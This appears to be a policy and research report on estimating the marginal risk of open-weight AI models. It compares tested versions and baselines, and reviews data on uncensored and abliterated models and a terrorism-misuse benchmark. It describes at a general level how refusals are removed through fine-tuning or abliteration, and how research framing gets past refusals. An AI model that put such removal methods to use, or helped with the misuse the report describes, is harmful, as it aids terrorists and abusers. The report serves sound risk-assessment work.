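# Marginal-risk assessment of open-weight AI models whose safeguards can be removed

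## Marginal risk, removable safeguards and the two choices an assessor makes

The marginal risk of an open-weight AI model is the harm that its publication adds to the harm that would happen anyway. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to a request. Some companies keep the weights on their own computers and let customers use the model only through an API, an interface that accepts requests and returns answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights online for anyone to download, run and modify. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China do this with their R1 and Qwen models, and OpenAI did it in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first such release since 2019.

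There are good reasons to publish weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, mentions that small teams can adapt models they could not afford to train, and that users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. But users can also remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and nobody can recall the copies. An assessor therefore has to judge a model before publication, even though other people will change it afterwards.

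### What stays with a downloaded copy

A safeguard is anything a developer or provider puts in place to stop a model from helping with harm. Bengio and colleagues divide safeguards into those that developers build into the weights and those that a provider operates while the model runs. An API customer encounters both kinds at once and has little reason to tell them apart. Only the built-in kind is sure to come with a downloaded copy.

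The provider's own measures include filters on requests and answers, monitoring for signs of abuse, identity checks and account bans. These depend on requests passing through the provider's computers, so they don't apply to someone who runs the model at home. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such tools trivial for a user to disable. The developer also can't withdraw a faulty model once people have downloaded its weights. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered its users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from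 Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

Trained refusals survive the download. Developers train a model on examples and human ratings until it declines harmful requests, and this training is stored in the weights, so every copy also declines them at first. Refusals are usually lost through fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. People fine-tune for ordinary reasons, such as improving a model's legal drafting or its command of a minority language. The same technique can undo refusals with fewer than 100 examples, according to the Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data also sometimes weakens refusals as an unintended side effect, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia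 AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

A developer can also leave hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues judge this filtering much less durable for niche topics than for whole fields of science or engineering. Tse and colleagues add that a user can still supply the missing material along with the request. The removal cost of a built-in safeguard is the money, data, skill and time needed to remove it without ruining the model. Its tamper resistance is how well it survives deliberate changes by someone who holds the weights.

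Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, but a user can benefit from a removal that someone else has made. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the model developer's. They are most concerned with transfer between these groups, as when a team removes a model's refusals once and shares the altered copy, which an ordinary user then downloads.

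People already share many models altered in this way. 10a Labs, in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), counted 3,471 original models with deliberately removed safeguards that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other people had repackaged each of them 2.4 times on average. These figures count repositories, not distinct sets of weights, and 41% of the entries are small models of three to eight billion parameters, which can run on a laptop or a consumer graphics card. The counts are therefore good evidence that altered copies of small models are easy to get, but weaker evidence about the largest open models, which need substantial computing power even to run.

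### Risk, marginal risk and uplift

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Where someone can put numbers on both, the products of the two, added up over all the possible harms, give the expected harm, in whatever unit suits the case (deaths a year, or dollars). Absolute risk is the total level. Marginal risk is the difference between two totals:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk in the comparison baseline

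The baseline is the situation from which the assessor measures added risk, such as a world without AI or a world with only the models already online.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) gave an early definition of marginal risk for open models and built a six-step framework around it. It defined marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. By January 2025, according to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there was "high-level consensus" that the risks of openness should be assessed through this kind of comparison. The report's definition covers decreases in risk as well as increases, which is sensible because defenders can download a model too.

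People ultimately care about total risk, but *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the research centre GovAI, gives a practical reason to estimate the difference in risk between two situations instead. Catastrophes are rare, depend on circumstances and leave little data, so the total is very hard to estimate, while a comparison can still be meaningful. The difference should be expressed in units of harm, not as a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates this with heart attacks and shark attacks. A 5% rise in heart attack deaths means vastly more additional deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths, because heart attacks kill so many more people to begin with.

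Experiments with people usually measure a narrower quantity called counterfactual uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with what they would otherwise have used. Uplift studies estimate it by comparing people who have the model with people who have, for instance, only the internet.

Estimating marginal risk from uplift takes further estimates, because a model could double a novice's chance of success and still add little risk if hardly any novices try or if some later obstacle stops nearly all of them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to make these estimates. Analysts first estimate the "baseline" risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI, using factors such as the chance that each tactic in an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does. Experts then judge how far a model with given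 test scores would change those factors, and a simulation combines their judgements into a range for the overall risk.

### Two choices behind one word

The formula leaves the assessor with two choices. The risk with the release depends on the condition in which people will use the new model, and the risk in the comparison baseline depends on what they would have had without it. "Baseline" can refer to either, so a sentence like "the baseline should be a model without safeguards" is ambiguous. It could mean that assessors should remove the new model's refusals before testing it, or that they should compare the new model, in whatever condition, with the altered copies of older models that people already have. From here on, this report uses a separate name for each choice.

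The *tested version* is the version of the new model whose risk the assessor estimates. It may be the model as released. It may be the safeguards-removed version, a copy that complies with harmful requests but has gained no other ability. Or it may be the strongest fine-tuned version, which no longer refuses and has also been trained to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field.

The choice can change a result greatly. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an OpenAI study of gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report a biology test on which the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained it further, the model scored above human experts on the same test. They attribute the gains across the biology tests partly to the loss of refusals and partly to added ability, which is a good reason to assess the two altered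 versions separately.

The *comparison baseline* is a separate choice, with many candidates. Williams and colleagues mention human performance, the world at an earlier date (with only the models of 2023, for example), the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. For an open-weight release, the baseline could also be the open models already online or the same new model offered only through an API. Comparing against the API version isolates the effect of publishing the weights from the effect of building the model.

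Assessors have often left this choice unstated. The consensus of January 2025 was to subtract a baseline, with much less agreement on which baseline to use. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* noted in 2024 that it was unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether it should include a company's own. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent on whether the baseline was a world before modern AI or a world with the most dangerous models already available.

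Neither choice settles the other. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss after fine-tuning it for harm and compared it with the open and closed models of the day. Another team could take the same altered model and compare it with web search, or take the unaltered model and compare it with the same rivals. A little notation keeps this straight. Let R be expected harm, B the tools that people have in the comparison baseline, and v the tested version of the new model. Then:

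marginal risk = R(B together with v) − R(B)

The release adds v to whatever is in B and takes nothing away, a detail that matters in the example below.

### One release, four answers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that some kind of expected harm is 100 units a year without AI. Existing open models with their safeguards removed raise it to 109. If the new model were the only AI available, harm would be 102 with the model as released and 112 with its safeguards removed. Suppose also that misusers pick whichever available model helps them most, so that two models together lead to as much harm as the more harmful one would alone.

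| Tested version | Compared with no AI | Compared with existing open models |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 102 − 100 = 2 | 109 − 109 = 0 |
| Safeguards removed | 112 − 100 = 12 | 112 − 109 = 3 |

The model as released adds 2 units of risk compared with a world without AI. Its refusals block most of the help a misuser could get from it, but they miss some harmful requests that look harmless, and some users find prompts that get past them.

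If the safeguards are removed and the baseline is still a world with no other models, the figure is 12 units. This measures everything the model's abilities contribute to misuse. It deliberately includes nine units of harm that people could already cause with older models.

Compared with existing models, the model as released adds no risk. Misusers already have altered copies of those models that comply, so they have no reason to switch to a new model that refuses most of their requests. The old models stay online whatever the developer does, so the risk with the release is still 109, and it is wrong to subtract 109 from 102 and conclude that the release lowers risk by 7 units.

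If the safeguards are removed, misusers do switch to the new model, and harm rises from 109 to 112. The 3 units the release adds are the new model's advantage over what misusers had before.

A developer willing to accept 5 added units would publish the model if the estimate were 2, 0 or 3, and would withhold it if the estimate were 12. The model is the same in all four cases, and only the assessor's assumptions differ. The estimate of 0 holds only until somebody shares an altered copy, after which the correct figure in that column is 3.

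The assumption that misusers simply take the most harmful model available is convenient but probably understates the risk. Williams and colleagues point out that people can combine two models with different strengths and do more harm than either would allow alone. They add that accidents, such as harm from bad health advice, are likely to grow with the number of users, even if the new model is no more harmful than its rivals. Either effect would raise the 0 and the 3. Benefits to defenders, which the example leaves out, would lower all four figures.

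Much of the disagreement about open-weight releases is over which version of the model to test and which baseline to compare it with. Some argue that an assessor should test the model as released, because most people will run it in that form and removing safeguards takes skill and effort. Others, including Tse and colleagues, argue that the assessor should examine what a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights, which means testing the model without its safeguards or even in its strongest fine-tuned version. On the baseline, some hold that only harm beyond what available models already make possible should count against a release, since withholding the new model would not prevent the rest. Others want a fixed baseline, such as a world without AI, or an absolute limit on total risk. They object to judging each open release against the one before it, which *Intolerable Risk Threshold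 Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls "a slippery slope".

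## The 2024 framework for the societal impact of open models

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues, 25 researchers from universities, companies and civil society groups, published a framework that strongly influenced the practice of judging an open release by the risk it adds. They thought that people argued past each other about open models because their claims were too imprecise. For example, one researcher would show that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and another would reply that the same information is on the internet. Neither had spelled out the comparison that determines whether the model adds risk. The framework lists six steps for doing so.

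The framework works well for specifying the comparison baseline but much less well for specifying which version of the model is tested. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* says that users can train a model's safeguards away, but none of the framework's six steps requires an assessor to state whether the tested model still has them.

### Five properties of open models

A foundation model is a large model that people adapt to many different tasks. Kapoor and colleagues call one open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer doesn't publish the code or training data. They trace the benefits and risks of open models to five properties.

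Open models are more widely accessible than closed ones, and conditions on who may download them are hard to enforce. When Meta released its LLaMA language models in March 2023, it gave the weights only to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence, but they soon leaked. People who obtain a model may still lack the skill or computing power to use it.

Open models are also easier to customise. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, compress it or remove parts of it. Some companies allow fine-tuning of closed models too (OpenAI did so for GPT-3.5), but with more restrictions and at greater cost. People can also run an open model on their own hardware.

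The remaining two properties are that the developer cannot take the model back or monitor how people use it. The paper notes an exception to the second. Some people run open models through hosting services such as Together or Amazon Bedrock, which know what models their customers are using, so a developer could arrange some moderation with the host.

The same properties produce the benefits. People other than the developer can help decide what a model is allowed to do, researchers can examine it, and small firms can build on it. Several of these benefits have limits. For instance, tracing how bias in the training data becomes bias in the model requires the data as well as the weights.

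### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues based the steps on threat modelling, a computer security method for working out who might attack a system and how. An assessor goes through the steps separately for each kind of misuse.

1. Threat identification. The assessor names the misuse, describes how someone would carry it out, and specifies who that someone is and what resources they have. A lone hacker and a state agency would use different methods.
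2. Existing risk without open models. The assessor establishes how much of this harm happens already. Scams, disinformation and cyberattacks all exist without any help from open models.
3. Existing defences without open models. Some are technical, such as spam filters. Others are legal, such as laws against distributing child sexual abuse material.
4. Evidence of marginal risk. With the existing risks and defences in view, the assessor looks for what open models change. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia duplicates a risk, and a scam email from a model meets the same filters as one from a person. A model fine-tuned to make sexual images of a particular person creates a new risk. Generated abuse images could also add risk by overwhelming police who coped before.
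5. Ease of defending against new risks. Defenders react to new threats, so the assessor estimates how well they could adapt. Open models may help them, for example by detecting disinformation.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions. The assessor writes down what the conclusion depends on, such as how fast models will improve, how cheap they will become to run and how quickly attackers will take them up.

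The second and third steps use a world without open models as the baseline, while the fourth uses "the status quo", which by February 2024 already included Llama 2, Stable Diffusion and many other open models. A world without open models is a sensible baseline for deciding whether to restrict them as a class, as governments were then considering. For a developer deciding whether to publish one more model, the two baselines can give very different answers, as in the two columns of the earlier example.

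The framework also allows hypothetical baselines, including an API-only release. The paper warns against assuming such a release would be safe, because API safeguards fail too.

### Seven studies, six of them incomplete

Kapoor and colleagues then used the steps to grade earlier research, choosing one study for each of seven kinds of misuse that people associate with open models. Hazell (2023) studied spear phishing (scam emails tailored to the recipient), and Musser (2023) studied disinformation. Seger and colleagues (2023) covered many risks, but Kapoor and colleagues graded only the section on cyberattacks. Gopal and colleagues (2023) studied biological weapons, and Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) studied scams that use cloned voices. Lakatos (2023) studied non-consensual intimate imagery, here meaning sexual images of real people made without their consent, and Thiel and colleagues (2023)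 studied computer-generated child sexual abuse material.

| Study | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | Ease of defence | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazell | full | partial | none | none | partial | none |
| Seger and colleagues | partial | none | partial | none | partial | none |
| Musser | full | partial | none | none | partial | full |
| Gopal and colleagues | full | none | partial | none | none | none |
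| Ovadya and Whittlestone | full | partial | partial | partial | partial | full |
| Lakatos | full | partial | none | partial | partial | none |
| Thiel and colleagues | full | full | full | full | full | full |

Nearly all the studies describe the threat clearly, but there are gaps in how they compare it with existing risks and defenses. For example, Musser showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but did not count the cost of distributing it through fake accounts that must evade moderation. The graders thought distribution probably costs more than writing. Gopal and colleagues ran an uplift trial with human participants, but did not compare the model's help with information already on the internet.

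Thiel and colleagues were the only ones to complete every step. They measured the existing problem and found that less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they studied was photorealistic and computer-generated. They showed that most of the generated material came from the open Stable Diffusion models, and explained how more of it would burden moderators and police. They also discussed possible defences and their weaknesses.

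The graders caution, in the paper and on their website, that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, only that the study doesn't demonstrate on its own that open models increase the risk. It doesn't demonstrate that they leave the risk unchanged either. The survey is also small. It includes one study for each kind of misuse, and the studies didn't need to have set out to compare open models with anything, so the survey illustrates a common gap but can't measure how common it was.

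### Two worked cases with opposite results

Kapoor and colleagues also took two kinds of misuse through all six steps themselves.

One example was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. Attackers have a natural advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Attackers already had good tools. Fuzzing, an old technique, feeds a program unexpected inputs until it breaks, and Metasploit is a free toolkit for testing a system's security. Defenders use such tools too, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that a single flaw does not give an attacker access to everything.

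The authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search for software flaws with open models. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for it, but it was unclear whether these relied on open models. Closed models did not look much safer. Their providers can monitor requests, but will struggle to tell whether a request to find flaws in code comes from an attacker or from the programmer who wrote it. Defenders could also use language models to widen the coverage of a fuzzer or to explain what a piece of malware does. The authors concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time.

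They said this result did not extend to writing malware, another cybersecurity risk that needed its own analysis. They complained that researchers often lump such threats together.

The other case was digitally altered intimate imagery, which also predates open models. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them with older face-swapping methods. But people could fine-tune open models to produce sexual images of a specific person, and once someone shared such a model, others could use it without expertise. The paper cited several real incidents with clear harm to victims.

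Defence was also harder because many image models run on a phone or laptop, so there is no realistic way to stop the models themselves from spreading. The authors thought it feasible to act against models tailored for this abuse and against the distribution of the images, but doubted how well laws would work on anonymous or encrypted channels. They judged the marginal risk considerable, and added that people would keep misusing the models already released even if future ones had robust safeguards.

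### Which version each case assumes

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" says that customisability makes alignment measures, including the training that makes a model refuse requests, ineffective because users can fine-tune them away. It notes that closed models have a similar problem when their providers allow fine-tuning.

The removal of safeguards is a large part of the paper's argument about sexual imagery. The paper contrasts closed models, whose developers can enforce guardrails, with open models, whose users can easily circumvent them. It gives the example of Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022 with filters against sexual content. Because users had the weights, they quickly got round the filters, and pornography made with offshoots of the model spread across the internet, some of it resembling real people. The risk that the paper calls considerable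 therefore comes from altered models. Some of these are safeguards-removed versions, while others are also fine-tuned on images of a particular person and are closer to the strongest fine-tuned version. An assessor who had tested Stable Diffusion only as released, with its filters on, would have missed most of the harm that followed.

The vulnerability case seems to concern ordinary released models. Its examples are two conversations, one with ChatGPT and one with Llama 2, at the time Meta's main open model. In each, a user shows the model a piece of code and asks about its security flaws, and the model finds a recently discovered one. The Llama 2 version was the one hosted on the chatbot site Poe, with no sign that anyone had altered it.

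Removing the model's refusals would have changed little here, because the question looks harmless and the model already answered it. Training it further for security work might have changed more. The low estimate therefore applies to the model as released and, by inference, to the version with its safeguards removed, but not to the strongest fine-tuned version. It also doesn't apply to malware, because a released model is likely to refuse an explicit request for malicious code, and removing its safeguards could make a large difference.

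Each case uses a version that more or less suits it, but the six steps would not lead another assessor to the same choice. In the earlier notation, the second and third steps describe B, the tools people have in the baseline, and no step specifies v, the tested version. The first step comes closest, because an attacker's resources determine whether they could fine-tune a model. But an assessor could name novices as the threat and test the model as released because novices can't alter it. The assessor could then complete every remaining step and still overlook the altered copy that novices will download from someone else.

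The fifth step, ease of defence, allows for safeguards inside the model. On this step, the paper gives Thiel and colleagues credit for discussing watermarks that are hard to remove and the deletion of abuse images from training data. However, the step does not include an estimate of what a safeguard costs to remove, so an assessor could count a model's refusals as a defence even if removing them costs very little.

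Elsewhere in the grading, the removal of safeguards comes up mostly in relation to closed models. "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" faults both Seger and colleagues and Gopal and colleagues for ignoring how people get past the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning or by jailbreaking (writing prompts that trick a model into complying). This criticism is fair, because if closed models are easy to misuse, the baseline risk is higher and an open release adds less to it. But people can also get past the safeguards of the new open model, which raises the estimate of marginal risk. The paper makes that point only once, under the sixth step, where it says that Gopal and colleagues should have examined whether people could fine-tune current models to give information about causing new kinds of pandemic, since this would increase the marginal risk.

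The most natural reading of the framework is that it covers altered versions of a model. It lists customisability as one of five distinctive properties of open models, so it would be odd to test only a copy that nobody has customised. On this reading, an assessor should test at least the version with safeguards removed wherever refusals would otherwise block the misuse. But the framework has no explicit instruction to do so, and two teams could follow all six steps for the same model and report different risks because one of them had removed the refusals first.

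### Limits the authors state

Kapoor and colleagues say that the framework is not a complete method for deciding whether to release a model. It provides no way to weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits, and it leaves out what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed. A finding of considerable or low marginal risk is therefore not enough to decide whether to release a model.

The framework also covers only known risks, because an assessor has to name a threat in the first step. This limit is more serious for open models than for closed ones, since the developer cannot withdraw the weights when an unforeseen danger emerges. The paper sets aside AI takeover scenarios as speculative, and its definition of marginal risk excludes accidents.

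Their last reservation is that the framework can show where cooperation would help but cannot bring it about. To reduce intimate-image abuse, for example, a model's developer would have to work with social media companies and with sites such as CivitAI, where people share image models.

### How the idea spread

The framework's central idea, marginal risk, is slightly older than the framework itself. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, December 2023) called marginal risk the critical question and named two baselines for it, closed models and pre-existing technology. It added that evidence was still quite limited.

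The full paper came out a week after the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public more than 50 questions about open models, according to an announcement from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The NTIA was preparing a report for the President. More than a dozen of the responses it quotes favour a marginal-risk approach. Many came from companies with a commercial interest in open models, such as Meta, Microsoft, GitHub and Databricks, and some used the idea to argue against restrictions. But the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on pandemics, also cited the framework with approval.

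NTIA adopted the approach in 2024 and made it stricter. In NTIA's *Background* chapter, a risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions. It must be greater for open models than for comparable closed ones. It must be greater than the risk from other technology, including search engines and smaller AI models. And it must come from future open models, in addition to the risk from those already released. The last condition removes the 2024 framework's ambiguity about whether the baseline is a world without open models or the status quo. A risk that is equally high in any one of these comparisons doesn't count, so the conditions together amount to using the baseline that makes the added risk smallest.

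The agency warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. It also knew that people could fine-tune away a model's safeguards and share the modified model, but its three conditions, like the six steps, don't specify which version to test.

NTIA also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may appear only after its release. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* called marginal risk extremely difficult to quantify and recommended that the government monitor the field. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised against restricting the wide availability of weights.

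The "high-level consensus" that the *International AI Safety Report* described in January 2025 followed these developments. It was not an entirely independent endorsement, because Kapoor, Bommasani and five of their coauthors on the framework were among the report's writers and senior advisers. But Elizabeth Seger, whose study they had graded as incomplete, was also among them. The consensus was about how to frame the question, and the same report noted that most research still did not evaluate the marginal risk of open models.

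A year later, Bengio and colleagues were less enthusiastic about marginal risk, calling it "one approach" and complex in practice. They also wrote that developers of open-weight models should test beyond the methods established for closed models, because people can alter open-weight models. Tse and colleagues went further in November 2026. They cite the 2024 framework for the comparison with existing tools, but list that comparison alongside a separate group of worst-case tests, in which developers attack their own model's safeguards and fine-tune it for harm before release. Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.3, co-wrote the document, so at least one major open-weight developer has now addressed in writing how harmful a deliberately altered model could be, a question the framework's six steps leave out.

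### Findings that newer models have overtaken

Kapoor and colleagues expected the risks to change as models and defences improved, and some of their findings no longer hold for current models. Their estimate for vulnerability detection was low partly because evidence was lacking, and partly because they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

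In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported growing evidence that criminals and state-associated groups were using AI in real cyberattacks. The evidence comes from security analyses by AI companies, which can see misuse of the models they host much more easily than misuse of downloaded ones, so the evidence is weaker for open models. But the report also put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests, so an ability seen in a hosted model soon becomes available for download. Anyone assessing a new model therefore can't rely on the 2024 estimate and has to repeat the framework's steps.

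The paper's evidence on biological weapons is also dated. In early 2024, it cited two recent studies in which access to language models did not significantly improve on internet access for finding the information an attack would require. It also questioned whether information was the main obstacle. In 2025, as Bengio and colleagues describe, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. This does not demonstrate the danger, but the older studies now offer little reassurance about newer models.

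## The case for assessing the model as released

The simplest answer to the question the 2024 framework leaves open is to test the model as the developer publishes it. Many developers have done this, and their reports on open-weight models commonly gave the share of harmful requests that the released version refuses. Wallace and colleagues criticise this practice because people can alter the weights. Some newer reports also give results for altered copies, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss. There are still good reasons to test the released version, and for some harms it is the only sensible choice.

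### The version that ordinary people run

Most people seem to use models as released. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that someone had weakened a text model's safeguards. Together they had 43.1 million recorded downloads by September 2025, compared with 38.4 million for a single unaltered model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Companies that run models for customers rarely offered altered ones. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, listed 529 models, one of them uncensored.

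These figures fit the remark by Bengio and colleagues that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. They also think that taking a model down from a hosting site deters many casual misusers, even though copies survive elsewhere. They say highly motivated malicious actors are an exception and remain a concern.

Refusals can be useful even if they are easy to remove. A person who, in a moment of anger, asks for help with a violent act may drop the idea when the model refuses and never think to look for an altered copy. Known cases suggest that people who plan violence often use the most familiar tool. According to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), a 16-year-old in Finland wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates in May 2025. Researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online extremism, saw extremists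 share prompts meant to get past chatbots' refusals and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

ChatGPT is a closed product, so these cases are only indirect evidence about users of open models. They probably also overrepresent hosted chatbots, whose records investigators can request from the company.

The version in everyday use matters even more for accidental harm. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, mentions parents who accuse chatbots of encouraging their children to harm themselves. Nobody in such a case is trying to get around a safeguard. To estimate how often a new model would encourage self-harm, an assessor has to test it with its safety training in place, because a stripped copy would behave differently and few of the people at risk would be using it. The released version doesn't perfectly match what people use either, since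 companies often fine-tune an open model before building it into a product, which can accidentally weaken its refusals. An assessor could check for this by testing a few copies fine-tuned on harmless data.

Another argument concerns responsibility, since the developer chose how to train the released model but did not choose what others later did to it. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. The creator of one popular tool for removing refusals told NPR that AI models are comparable to search engines, and that criminals use them because they are tools.

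This argument is about blame, but a marginal-risk assessment is meant to predict how much harm a release would add. Even if the person who altered the model deserves all the blame, the harm belongs in the estimate unless another model would have served them equally well, because it would not have happened without the release.

### What a benchmark of mostly released models found

In July 2026 the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism published the pilot of a benchmark for terrorist misuse. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports that testers put roughly 90 questions based on real terrorist activity to each of 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed, for a total of almost 2,500 questions. They asked each question once, in English, without follow-ups. The pilot covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse that the organisation had listed.

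Around a third of the answers gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of answers, the model began with a refusal and then supplied the content. A test that looked only for words of refusal could therefore have counted 72% of answers as refusals.

The models also complied more often, 42% of the time rather than 17%, when the testers presented a request as research without changing its technical content. They refused about 80% of questions about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or getting firearms.

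The headline figure covers two altered copies of open models as well as released models. The altered copies complied with 89% and 100% of requests, but excluding them would lower the figure only modestly. If every model answered the same number of questions and every compliant answer from the altered copies counted as usable help, the share for the other 25 models would still be about 27%.

Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor because real users can rephrase a question or keep asking. They are a floor for how much help people can get from these models, but the pilot did not measure how much harm that help would cause. Its "uplift" score grades the text of the answers, and nobody tried to use them, so it does not measure counterfactual uplift in the sense used here. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that AI may get information to an attacker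 faster but is unlikely to make an attack more successful.

The pilot supports the case for testing the released version in some ways and weakens it in others. It found serious faults that developers could fix before release, as well as differences between models. Claude and Falcon3 did best, while two Mistral models were near the bottom with the altered copies. A test of refusals in stripped copies would have missed these differences, because such copies comply with nearly everything. But the argument that refusals stop casual misuse looks weaker if a casual user can get past many of them by claiming to be a researcher.

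### One removal, many downloads

Bengio and colleagues' point about skill is limited because users can download copies that someone else has altered. The number of people who can alter a model is therefore a poor guide to how many can use an altered one.

Altered models are clearly available, but counts of them differ. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for several dozen terms that suggest a model has been altered, then had a language model sort the 17,727 results, without human checks of its accuracy. It found 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 copies that other people had compressed or repackaged, mostly to run on ordinary computers. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) started from models and datasets already known to be uncensored and traced which other models derived from them. WYSU reports only models changed by abliteration, a method that edits a model's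 weights to suppress refusals.

| Source | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies, January 2024 to March 2026 | Models whose refusals someone deliberately removed |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 repositories by September 2025 | Text models matching terms such as "uncensored", but also "roleplay" |
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 models by July 2025 | Altered models, their compressed copies, and models released without safeguards |
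| WYSU | Over 6,000 by May 2026, against about 600 in 2024 | Abliterated models only |

Lin and colleagues' total is the least suitable for this purpose. Seven of the ten most downloaded models on their list are original releases, such as Mistral-7B and GPT-Neo, that nobody had modified to remove safeguards. These seven account for about 40% of all downloads in the study.

After a tool that automates safeguard removal came out in late 2025, the number of altered models produced each month, excluding repackaged copies, rose from about 89 to about 338, by 10a Labs' count. Only 24% of the people who alter models also repackage them. Three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged copies. One of those accounts and its models are no longer on Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says that copies of the models persist elsewhere.

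Altered models mostly do what their makers intend. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. The altered models complied with 80.0% on average and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. Lin and colleagues found that 12 abliterated models complied with 68% of harmful requests, compared with 12.5% for the models they came from. The answers may not be correct or useful, but a released model's refusal rate can't be used to predict what its altered copies will do.

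### Use, and the missing evidence on harm

Downloads are a rough measure of use. Sokhansanj points out that one person may download the same model repeatedly, for instance each time they rent a new cloud computer. Hugging Face also had no download figures for 837 of the repositories. But one download can serve many people. Lin and colleagues describe Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, which ran altered models under its own names, so its users did not need to download a model or remove its safeguards. 10a Labs found 110 applications that mention the messaging service Telegram, where altered models can run as chatbots for people with no technical skill.

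It is harder to say what people do with these models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an altered model, and classed 25% as explicitly malicious. Lin and colleagues had two people review 229 applications and judged 14, or 6%, to be built for malicious services. All 14 offered role-play or storytelling that the researchers class as "not safe for work", and one imitated Hitler. The two teams searched differently and set different thresholds for what counts as malicious, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate of criminal use. On three underground forums, Lin and colleagues found only 32 relevant listings among 16,106, although a search by model name would miss sellers who hide which model they use.

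Direct evidence of harm from altered text models is mostly anecdotal. WYSU reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI assisted terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, but this count covers all kinds of AI tools. Because altered models run on private computers, a lack of known cases is weak evidence that they do little harm.

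Image models are the exception, as the earlier case of Stable Diffusion illustrates. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### Where the released version is the right one to test

For deliberate misuse, the choice depends on how many misusers turn to an altered copy and how much more it helps them. Let s be the share of misusers who use an altered copy, r the average harm per misuser with the released model, and a the average harm with the altered one. Then:

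average harm per misuser = (1 − s)r + sa

Suppose that one in ten people who misuse the model use an altered copy, and that harm is proportional to the share of requests that get useful help. Suppose this share is 0.32 for the released model and 0.95 for the altered copy, roughly as in the terrorism pilot. The average across everyone misusing the model is then 0.9 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.383. An assessor who tested only the released model would report 0.32, about a sixth too low, which is a tolerable error given how uncertain the other inputs are.

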